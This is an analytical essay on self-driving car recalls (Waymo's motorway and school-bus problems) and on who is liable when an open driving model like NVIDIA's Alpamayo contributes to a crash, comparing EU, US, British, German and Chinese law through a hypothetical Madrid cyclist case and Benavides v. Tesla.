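In the autumn, Waymo cars again drove into closed lanes. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counts eight events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The next day a Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder as it tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic. On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's motorways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", according to Potter in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

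Waymo then stopped motorway trips nationwide. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (KQED, 2026) reports that California's ban stays in place until Waymo corrects the problem.

On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed motorway lanes and one for junctions where police direct traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the second followed a collision. The car had been obeying an officer's directions when something briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo had finished the update for junctions on 6 November. It had no update yet for closed lanes and was keeping its cars off motorways in the meantime.

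Each time, the hazard was a car travelling fast where people may be working, but the triggers differed. A closed ramp, a gap between cones and a moving police roadblock look quite different on camera. A test set built from the April events would probably not have contained the May ones. After a recall, the automaker should therefore test the scenes that led to the recall and also search for other situations that could create the same hazard.

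Waymo needed more than one attempt to fix each problem, despite large advantages over the example automaker. It had its own fleet, full recordings, remote assistants and the engineers who wrote the software, and its cars have far fewer injury crashes than average human drivers. An automaker is being optimistic if it assumes in its safety case that the first fix will work.

### What recall records leave out

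Recall reports cover only failures that somebody noticed and a manufacturer judged to be safety defects. A company that monitors its cars closely may file more recalls than a careless competitor with worse software. In October 2025, NHTSA expected that Waymo's cars had already passed other school buses before the Atlanta event, because they had driven so far. Records also depend on companies being honest. Cruise initially failed to tell federal regulators that its car had dragged the pedestrian about six metres, and later paid penalties for the omission.

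The number of vehicles in a recall shows how many may have the defect, not how often it caused a failure. In its school bus report, Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars had the defect because they ran the same software, but it listed 12 citations. To calculate a failure rate, an engineer needs the number of failures and the amount of driving, preferably measured by how often the cars encountered the trigger. Cruise's report was unusually helpful because it included an estimate that a similar collision might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Zoox's December 2025 recall followed 62 known events, but that figure is hard to judge without the number of turns its cars had made.

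The form also has a field for the cause of the defect. Waymo left this field empty in its 2025 and 2026 reports on school buses, floods and construction zones, although two of the reports give some explanation elsewhere. An engineer who wants to turn a recall into a test case may have to guess at the details.

No known recall has involved an open reasoning model, but the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models are only now due. Recall records can therefore show how quickly companies repair conventional and in-house driving software, but not whether a fine-tuned reasoning model is easier or harder to repair.

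### When the carmaker didn't write the software

An E in a recall number, such as 25E084, means equipment, and a V means vehicles. All of Waymo's recalls are equipment recalls. The car that passed the bus in Austin was a Jaguar I-Pace, but Waymo had developed the driving system, diagnosed the fault and filed the report. Pony.ai did the same in 2022 after one of its self-driving cars hit a road divider in California, recalling the software on three vehicles made by another company.

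In Tesla's December 2023 Autosteer recall, by contrast, the carmaker filed and the supplier did not. The recall covered every version of Autosteer, including the one in cars built before late 2016, which used a camera chip and image recognition from Mobileye. Later cars used Tesla's own software. NHTSA diagnosed the defect, and Tesla filed the recall while disagreeing with the agency's analysis. The defect concerned how the car kept its driver attentive, which was Tesla's responsibility, so NHTSA did not need to decide whether Mobileye's perception was at fault.

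That question arose in 2016, after a fatal crash in which a Tesla with Mobileye's system hit a white trailer. Tesla blamed the poor contrast between the trailer and the sky, but Mobileye replied that its automatic braking was designed to prevent rear-end collisions, not to handle a vehicle crossing the road. NHTSA closed its investigation without finding a defect or requesting a recall. The two companies had a contract and engineers who knew the product, but they still gave different explanations in public. An automaker using a downloaded model would have to investigate without the developer's help, though it could replay the crash through the model, since it would have the weights.

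### One set of weights in many makes of car

Under Part 573, if original equipment is in the cars of only one manufacturer, a report from either that manufacturer or the supplier is enough. If several manufacturers fitted it, the supplier must report the equipment, and each carmaker must report its own vehicles. Takata, for example, filed reports on its airbag inflators, which could explode and throw metal fragments at the driver, and the carmakers that had fitted them then recalled their own models. The recall eventually covered about 67 million inflators in the United States.

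If three makes of car ran unmodified copies of Alpamayo 2 Edge, the situation would most resemble the Takata case. The legal definition of equipment includes any system or component of a vehicle as originally manufactured, and Waymo already reports its software as equipment, so NVIDIA might have to file a report as the component's maker. It could object that it published a file and never supplied a car part, and no court or regulator seems to have settled whether that matters. Either way, each carmaker would have to recall its own cars.

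The rule fits less well once the automakers have changed the model. After fine-tuning, each company has its own network and could count as the manufacturer of both the equipment and the car. After distillation, the vehicle may contain none of NVIDIA's weights. If training on Alpamayo's labels caused three separate models to miss cyclists at dusk, the law might treat this as three unrelated defects. The rule also covers only equipment that was in the car when its first buyer received it, so its wording may not cover weights installed in a later update.

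Finding the affected cars would also be a problem. On the Part 573 form, an equipment maker lists the manufacturers that bought the defective product. Takata could do this because it knew its customers. NVIDIA's model has been downloaded more than 600,000 times, and its licence doesn't require automakers to tell NVIDIA which cars use the model.

A shared fault can stay hidden because each company sees only part of the evidence. Suppose ten automakers have the same fault, each averages two incidents a month, and each investigates if it sees five in a month. If incidents occur at random, a given company has about a 5% chance of reaching five in any month. If the ten pooled their reports, they would average 20 a month and almost certainly notice the fault. NHTSA helps to combine the evidence by collecting reports of certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance, but these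 don't include cases where a car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone.

If automakers knew that they shared a model, a recall by one would give the others their first warning. The recalling automaker could help by listing the original model's name, release and cryptographic file hash in its recall report, even if its own network is several steps removed from that model. Other companies could then compare the hash with their records and test their own cars for the same fault.

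## Who is liable when an open model contributes to a crash

A recall prevents further crashes but doesn't compensate anyone a car has already hit. Suppose the example automaker sells its Level 4 cars in Madrid from 2027. One evening in 2028, one of the cars is driving itself west into low sun at 45 km/h and hits a cyclist without slowing down. She survives with a spinal injury, and her losses come to €1 million. Investigators find that Alpamayo 2 Super had often failed to label cyclists at dusk in the automaker's recordings. The distilled driving model learned to overlook them, and so did the radar check's classifier, which the automaker had trained on the same labels.

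The law separately determines who compensates the cyclist in this crash, who can recover that money from whom, who must recall the cars, and who answers to the regulator. The recall duty falls on the automaker, as it usually does. The rest depends on the country and on how the automaker used the model.

### What the cyclist can claim in the EU

The main EU law is *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), on liability for defective products. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the date from 9 December.) Cars sold earlier remain under the 1985 directive. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law.

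Liability under the directive is strict, so the cyclist doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. She has to prove that the car was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as the public is entitled to expect or as the law requires. A warning in the owner's manual about cyclists in low sun wouldn't protect the automaker, because a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

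The directive explicitly covers software, whether it runs in the car or in the cloud, and treats anything built into a product as a component, including intangible items. The automaker is liable for the whole car, including defective components it chose to integrate. The maker of a defective component can be liable too, and the cyclist may claim the full amount from either company. A third party's share of the blame doesn't reduce what she receives, but her own fault can, for example if she was riding without lights.

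In practice she would probably claim first from the car's motor insurer, since EU law makes liability insurance compulsory and lets victims claim from the insurer directly. If the insurer pays, it can take over her claim against the automaker.

The automaker has a defence if it can prove that the state of scientific and technical knowledge didn't allow anyone to discover the defect. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, regardless of what the company knew. Showing that it never saw NVIDIA's training data probably wouldn't be enough, because engineers could have found this fault by testing the model on dusk clips with cyclists.

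The manufacturer can't blame a later software update that it supplied or authorised. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the car went on the market, although many cars stay on the road for longer. A substantial modification, which can be a software update, starts a new ten-year period.

### Proving a defect in a neural network

The cyclist can't inspect the driving model, but if she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the directive allows the court to order the automaker to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. This could include the car's logs, the label audits and the safety case. According to the directive's recitals, a court may also require a defendant to compile new documents from its records.

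The court must presume that the car was defective if the automaker fails to disclose this evidence, or if the claimant shows that the car broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm. Where the law requires a data recorder, not having one can count as such a breach. The court must also presume a defect if the car obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A Level 4 car driving into a visible cyclist might count as an obvious malfunction, though the automaker could argue that a careful human would also have missed her in that light.

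A further presumption applies in complex cases. If the injured person still faces excessive difficulty proving her claim after the automaker has disclosed its evidence, she only has to show that a defect was likely, or that it was a likely cause of her injury. The recitals give machine learning as an example of such complexity, and she can show this difficulty without explaining how the AI works. The automaker can rebut any of these presumptions.

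*OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic could face civil liability in EU* (Bertuzzi, 2024) quotes the law professor Christiane Wendehorst, who calls this provision a "loose cannon" because nobody can easily predict how national courts will apply it.

The presumptions are riskier for an automaker that uses a downloaded model. It wouldn't breach a disclosure order by failing to hand over 115,000 hours of NVIDIA's recordings that it doesn't have, but without them it would find it harder to rebut a presumption of defect. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so both sides may be unable to get the data from NVIDIA unless NVIDIA is also a defendant.

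### When the developer is liable too

Bertuzzi considers a very similar case, in which an AI model causes an automated car to hit someone. The model's developer would be liable alongside the carmaker, unless the model was free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But NVIDIA would have several other defences, and their strength depends on what the automaker did with the downloaded model.

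| Use of the model | Automaker's liability to the cyclist | NVIDIA's liability to the cyclist |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 2 Edge runs unmodified in the car | Yes, if the car is defective | Possible, as maker of a defective component |
| The automaker fine-tunes the weights | Yes | Harder to establish, because NVIDIA can blame the fine-tuning |
| The automaker distils the model or trains on its labels | Yes | Unlikely, because the car contains none of NVIDIA's weights |

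If the weights are unmodified, NVIDIA could still escape liability by proving that the defect came from the car's design, such as a badly placed camera. If the model has been fine-tuned, NVIDIA could try to show that the fault probably didn't exist when it released the model. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control becomes the manufacturer of the modified product. NVIDIA can't send updates to cars that run a downloaded copy of the weights, which supports the argument that it gave up control on release. A supplier that keeps updating the software in the car can't easily argue that it gave up control.

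The cyclist's claim against NVIDIA would be weak because the example automaker used distillation. A component has to be built into the product or connected with it, and the teacher model never left the data centre. NVIDIA could also argue that labels are information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. Bertuzzi mentions *Krone*, a related ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on the content of a newspaper. But the directive does cover software used as a tool, and no court has decided such a case, so a lawyer might still argue that Alpamayo was itself a defective product and that its bad labels led to the injury.

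### Whether a free release is commercial

Free and open-source software falls outside the directive if its release isn't part of a commercial activity. If Alpamayo is excluded on this basis, NVIDIA owes the cyclist nothing under the directive, even if the model's unmodified weights caused the crash. The automaker remains liable because it put the software on the market as part of a car.

NVIDIA has a reasonable argument that the exclusion applies. It charges nothing for the weights and lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. Under the recitals, posting open-source software on a public repository doesn't normally count as making it available on the market. Their examples of commercial supply are software provided for a price or in exchange for personal data that the supplier uses for other purposes. The exclusion exists to protect research and innovation, and a developer might stop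 publishing weights if it faced claims from every country where someone used its model to drive a car.

The opposing argument starts from the directive's definition of making a product available, which covers commercial supply even if the product is free. One example in the recitals is a product given away in a sponsoring campaign. NVIDIA announced Alpamayo 2 Super as "Now Available for Commercial Use" and described a path from its cloud models to production vehicles. NVIDIA also tells users that its models are designed or optimised for its own processors, which it sells to automakers. The law firm Orrick notes in *The EU AI Act* (2024) that an open release can draw attention to a provider's paid services.

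The recitals also treat supply by non-profit organisations as non-commercial in principle, but contain no similar presumption for companies. The recitals of another EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, are more explicit, and count a free software platform as commercial if the manufacturer uses it to make money from other services. Those recitals wouldn't bind a court applying the liability directive, but a judge might find them persuasive.

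The argument that the release is commercial seems stronger, because NVIDIA's business gains whenever an automaker builds on Alpamayo. A university that published a similar model without selling anything would have a much better claim to the exclusion.

Open weights also may not count as open-source software. In discussing the AI Act, *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) notes that most open-weight models would fail a strict definition that requires the release of training data. As the consultancy inno3 explains, EU laws use different criteria for their open-source exemptions, so Alpamayo could qualify for the AI Act's exemption and still fall under the liability directive.

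### Why the licence affects only the automaker

After paying the cyclist €1 million, the automaker or its insurer would want to recover some of it from NVIDIA. The main obstacle is the licence, OpenMDW-1.1. *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), which submitted the licence to the Open Source Initiative for review on behalf of the Linux Foundation, includes the full text. The providers supply the materials "as is" and give no warranty of accuracy, fitness for a particular purpose or freedom from hidden defects. They accept no liability for any claim, "whether in an action of contract, tort or otherwise". The user is "solely responsible" for any due diligence on the model.

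The cyclist never agreed to the model's terms, and even if she had, the directive doesn't allow a contract to limit a company's liability to an injured person. The automaker accepted the terms by using the model, so the disclaimer in them can prevent it from recovering the money it pays her.

The directive lets a company that has compensated a victim pursue others liable for the same damage, subject to national law. It also specifically allows a small software company to agree with a manufacturer that the manufacturer won't seek recourse from it. NVIDIA is far too large to use that rule. A lawyer could argue that the rule implies large developers can't obtain such a waiver, but NVIDIA could reply that the directive otherwise leaves recourse to national law, which often lets businesses allocate losses as they like.

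National law can also limit the disclaimer. German law, for example, doesn't let a company exclude liability in advance for its own intentional wrongdoing, and German courts review standard terms even in contracts between businesses. OpenMDW-1.1's warranty disclaimer applies only as far as the law permits. The license specifies no governing law, so the two companies might first have to argue about which country's rules apply. Suing NVIDIA over the crash wouldn't end the automaker's right to use the model, because only patent and copyright suits do that.

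Lawyers also disagree about the due-diligence wording. Dolan says it only allocates risk and creates no duty. Chestek (2026), a lawyer taking part in the review, replied in *For Approval* that "solely responsible" can be read as an obligation, and asked why the paragraph exists if the "as is" disclaimer already covers the risk. The automaker bears the loss even if Dolan is right, but if Chestek is right, NVIDIA might argue that an automaker that never audited the labels had broken the licence.

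A supply contract usually deals with these questions in advance. In an indemnity clause, the supplier promises to reimburse the automaker for claims caused by defects in its product. The contract typically caps the reimbursement, requires prompt notice of claims and specifies who controls the legal defence. If the supplier of a closed driving model had agreed to bear 60% of such losses, the automaker would recover €600,000 of the €1 million. A contract can also require the supplier to carry insurance, so that there is money to cover claims if the supplier becomes insolvent.

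Suppliers' indemnities commonly exclude faults that the customer introduced by modifying the product, so an automaker that fine-tuned a purchased model might lose its cover. Even with an indemnity in place, the cyclist can still claim the full amount from the automaker.

A free model comes without an indemnity, so an automaker should count the value of that indemnity as part of the model's cost. Suppose its 10,000 cars drive 110 million km a year, and a model fault causes one injury costing €1 million every 20 million km. The expected cost is €5.5 million a year, or €550 per car. An indemnity covering 60% of that would be worth €330 per car each year, before legal fees.

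### How US law treats the same supply chain

If the same crash happened in the United States, the cyclist would sue mainly under state law. Most states have adopted strict product liability, according to the European Law Institute's *Liability for Defective Software Under the New EU Product Liability Regime* (2026). American legal summaries have traditionally defined a product as something tangible, but courts no longer rule out treating software as one.

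The component-seller doctrine governs when a supplier is liable for a finished product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of the law that courts may adopt, contains an influential version. Under it, a component maker is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the maker took a substantial part in integrating the component into the product's design and the integration made the product defective. A developer that only posts weights doesn't take part in the integration, but one whose engineer helps an automaker tune the braking might. This gives developers a legal reason to avoid such work.

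The *Restatement* also covers products that a company gives away to promote other commercial activity, so releasing a model for free wouldn't necessarily protect NVIDIA from liability in a state that follows the *Restatement*.

A model's developer can also be liable for failing to warn of a danger it knew or should have known about. NVIDIA would point to its model card, where it tells developers who use the model to make sure it meets their industry's requirements and calls trustworthy AI "a shared responsibility". Courts often expect less detailed warnings when the user is an expert company. But a general recommendation to test would be much weaker protection if NVIDIA had unpublished internal results showing that the model missed cyclists at dusk.

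When a product has been modified, courts in many states consider whether it reached the user without substantial change. Distillation is about as large a change as an automaker could make. NVIDIA would argue that a different network, which it never saw, caused the cyclist's injury.

### What Benavides v. Tesla decided

The best-known American verdict on driving software concerns Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car ran a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

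In August 2025 a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* puts the total compensation at about $129 million and Tesla's share at roughly $43 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone.

Florida divides compensation by share of fault, so Tesla didn't owe the share assigned to the driver, McGee. Under the new EU directive, a carmaker liable for the same crash would owe the victims full compensation and would have to seek the driver's share from him. The directive doesn't provide for punitive damages.

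The plaintiffs argued that the car had three design defects: Autopilot worked on roads it wasn't designed for, checked the driver's attention through the steering wheel instead of a camera, and didn't brake for hazards outside its lane. In a June 2025 order on expert evidence, the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025) allowed an expert to testify that a system is defective if drivers can use it outside its ODD. Tesla's own expert had admitted that the company could have restricted Autopilot to suitable roads. Tesla objected that no industry standard required this, but the court noted that compliance with standards is only evidence, not proof, that a product isn't defective.

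*Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed jointly with other groups in support of Tesla's appeal of the verdict, argues that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented the crash, that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator, and that more automatic braking would have caused more false alarms. It also warns that companies will leave out useful safety features if including one exposes them to claims that they should have included more. The false-alarm argument has some force, since unnecessary braking does cause crashes. But it doesn't answer the complaint about the ODD, because preventing Autopilot from switching on in the wrong place involves no sudden braking.

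Carrier Management (2026) reports that the trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked that court to overturn the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times Tesla's compensatory share. That limit would reduce the total from $243 million to about $170 million. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court appears not to have ruled by early December.

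If the verdict stands, the example automaker can't assume that a distracted driver will bear all the fault for a crash of its Level 2 version. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes that fatal Autopilot crashes since 2016 have repeatedly involved use outside the ODD. The case doesn't settle how a jury would divide fault between an automaker and an outside developer, because Tesla wrote the software itself. A Level 4 version would have no driver to bear the 67% of fault that the jury assigned to the driver in this case.

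### Britain, Germany and China

Some countries let victims collect compensation before anyone settles whether the car was defective. In Britain, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The victim doesn't have to prove a defect or anyone's fault. The insurer can then claim from whoever else is liable, including the automaker. If the owner failed to install a safety-critical update, the insurer must still pay the victim but can try to recover the money from the owner.

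The insurer's claim against the automaker would probably rely on negligence or on the Consumer Protection Act 1987. It isn't clear whether that Act covers software without a physical medium, but it does cover a car that contains the software. The new EU directive doesn't apply in Britain.

Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised car needs an authorised self-driving entity, a company that answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The regulator can require that company to correct faults, fine it or suspend the car's authorisation. Hiding safety information can be a crime. The automaker is the obvious candidate to be the self-driving entity. A software developer could take on the role, but one that only publishes model weights has no reason to volunteer.

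In Germany, a car's registered keeper is liable for injuries the car causes, even if the keeper is not at fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. For accidents that happen while an automated system is driving, the limit for deaths and injuries is €10 million, twice the usual amount. The cyclist's €1 million would fall well within it. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the automaker. Level 4 cars also need a technical supervisor, a person who can switch off the system remotely or approve a manoeuvre.

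In China, compulsory motor insurance pays first, and traffic law determines who bears the remaining loss. The Civil Code lets the victim of a defective product claim from either its producer or its seller, and whichever pays can recover from the one responsible for the defect. Shenzhen's 2022 rules hold the driver responsible if the car has one, and otherwise the owner or manager. Whoever is held responsible can then recover from the producer or seller if a defect caused the crash.

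| Place | Who usually pays the cyclist first | Whom the payer can pursue | Who mainly answers to the regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid | Motor insurer or automaker | Automaker, then possibly NVIDIA | Automaker, as holder of the type approval |
| Florida | Each company or person the jury finds liable, or its insurer | Depends on contracts and shares of fault | Automaker |
| Britain | Motor insurer | Automaker, or another party at fault | Authorised self-driving entity |
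| Germany | Keeper's insurer | Automaker | Automaker, with separate duties for the keeper and supervisor |
| Shenzhen | Compulsory insurer, then driver, owner or manager | Producer or seller | Automaker, and the operator of a driverless service |

The regulator's penalty can be much larger than the victim's claim. The European Commission can fine a manufacturer up to €30,000 for each vehicle that breaks the type-approval rules, or up to €300 million for 10,000 cars. NVIDIA has no comparable duty for a car it didn't build, although it may have documentation duties under the AI Act.

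### Does automaker liability create the right incentive?

There are good reasons to leave the cost with the automaker. It chose the model, decided where the car may drive and could have audited the labels. It can buy insurance and include the premium in the car's price. If dusk tests cost €500,000 and prevent one €1 million injury, liability gives it a financial reason to run them. If one company is responsible, the cyclist also avoids a long dispute over which part of a neural network failed.

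*Mitigating Cyber Risk* argues that broad liability standards favour closed models because they place a disproportionate burden on open-weight developers, who can't see or control what others do with their models. The paper is about cyber risk, but such standards could also favour closed driving models, which would leave automakers without the weights they need to replay a crash.

The objection to holding an automaker liable for the whole system is that it can't correct flaws it can't see. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that whoever controls the part of a system that failed should be liable for the failure. A company that assembles a system doesn't become responsible for parts it can't control merely because a record names it as the system's owner. On this view, the automaker would be liable for its label audit, its radar check and its choice of roads, and NVIDIA for gaps in its private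 training data.

Suppose NVIDIA could search its own records for €50,000 and discover that the training data has too few examples of cyclists at dusk, while each automaker would need €500,000 of tests to find the same fault. If ten automakers use the model, they spend €5 million together, and any that skip the tests put people at risk. The automakers bear all the liability, even though finding the fault costs them more. NVIDIA still has a commercial reason to look, because crashes would damage its chip business, but it wouldn't pay for the injuries.

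The objection is stronger for finding faults than for fixing them. Once the automaker knows about this fault, it can collect new clips and retrain its network without NVIDIA's help. It could also have kept the car off west-facing roads at sunset, or chosen another model. Liability gives it a reason to do these things.

Dividing liability to the victim according to each company's control would also be hard. Engineers may be unable to trace the failure to one cause, and the cyclist shouldn't have to wait while experts argue about it. It makes more sense to keep the automaker fully liable to her and consider control when the companies divide the cost between themselves. The licence's disclaimer largely prevents them from dividing it, but a narrow exception could help. A developer would lose the disclaimer's protection if it knew of a specific dangerous fault and didn't publish it. This would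 place little burden on an honest developer and would give automakers the information they lack.

The EU has no such rule for AI. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to claim compensation from a negligent AI developer. According to *Trustworthy Agentic AI*, the Commission withdrew the proposal in October 2025 because the Parliament and Council couldn't agree. Negligence claims against developers therefore depend on each country's ordinary law.

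### The safety case as evidence

After the Madrid crash, the cyclist's lawyers would ask for the safety case. Under strict liability, a careful process doesn't excuse a defective car, but the safety case could still help the automaker by showing what the company tested and why its choices met reasonable safety expectations. For example, sound tests of the distilled model with cyclists in low sun could rebut a presumption of defect.

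A safety case helps more in a negligence claim, where the dispute is about care, because it records what the engineers knew and how they responded. It may also help against punitive damages, which American courts reserve for especially bad conduct. The Chamber argues in its brief that Florida law bars punitive damages when a product meets all industry standards, and the appeal court is now considering that point.

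A safety case can also hurt the automaker in court. For the example car, it should list Alpamayo's unknown training data as a residual risk and disclose that the driving model and the radar check shared a source of labels. A lawyer could read that entry to a jury and ask why the automaker released the car anyway. The entry needs to include the answer, such as the results of separate dusk tests and the reason for accepting the remaining risk. If a defeater is listed without a response, the lawyer could argue that the company knew about the problem and did nothing.

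The operational design domain (ODD) is especially awkward for the automaker. If the safety case supports driving only in one city below 50 km/h, but the car lets the feature start elsewhere, the automaker has documented a limit it failed to enforce. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used Tesla's manual as similar evidence.

Writing less down, which some managers may think is safer, is a poor strategy in the EU, where a court can presume a defect if a company withholds relevant evidence. In Tesla's case, Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned the company for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that Tesla had said didn't exist.

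Repairs carry less legal risk than managers might fear. Under the EU directive, a later update doesn't by itself show that the earlier version was defective. A recall creates no presumption of a defect either, although a court may take the recall into account. US federal courts generally don't admit a later repair as proof that the original product was defective. The automaker can therefore correct the dusk fault in its other cars without conceding the cyclist's claim. Leaving the fault in place would make the next claim much harder to defend.
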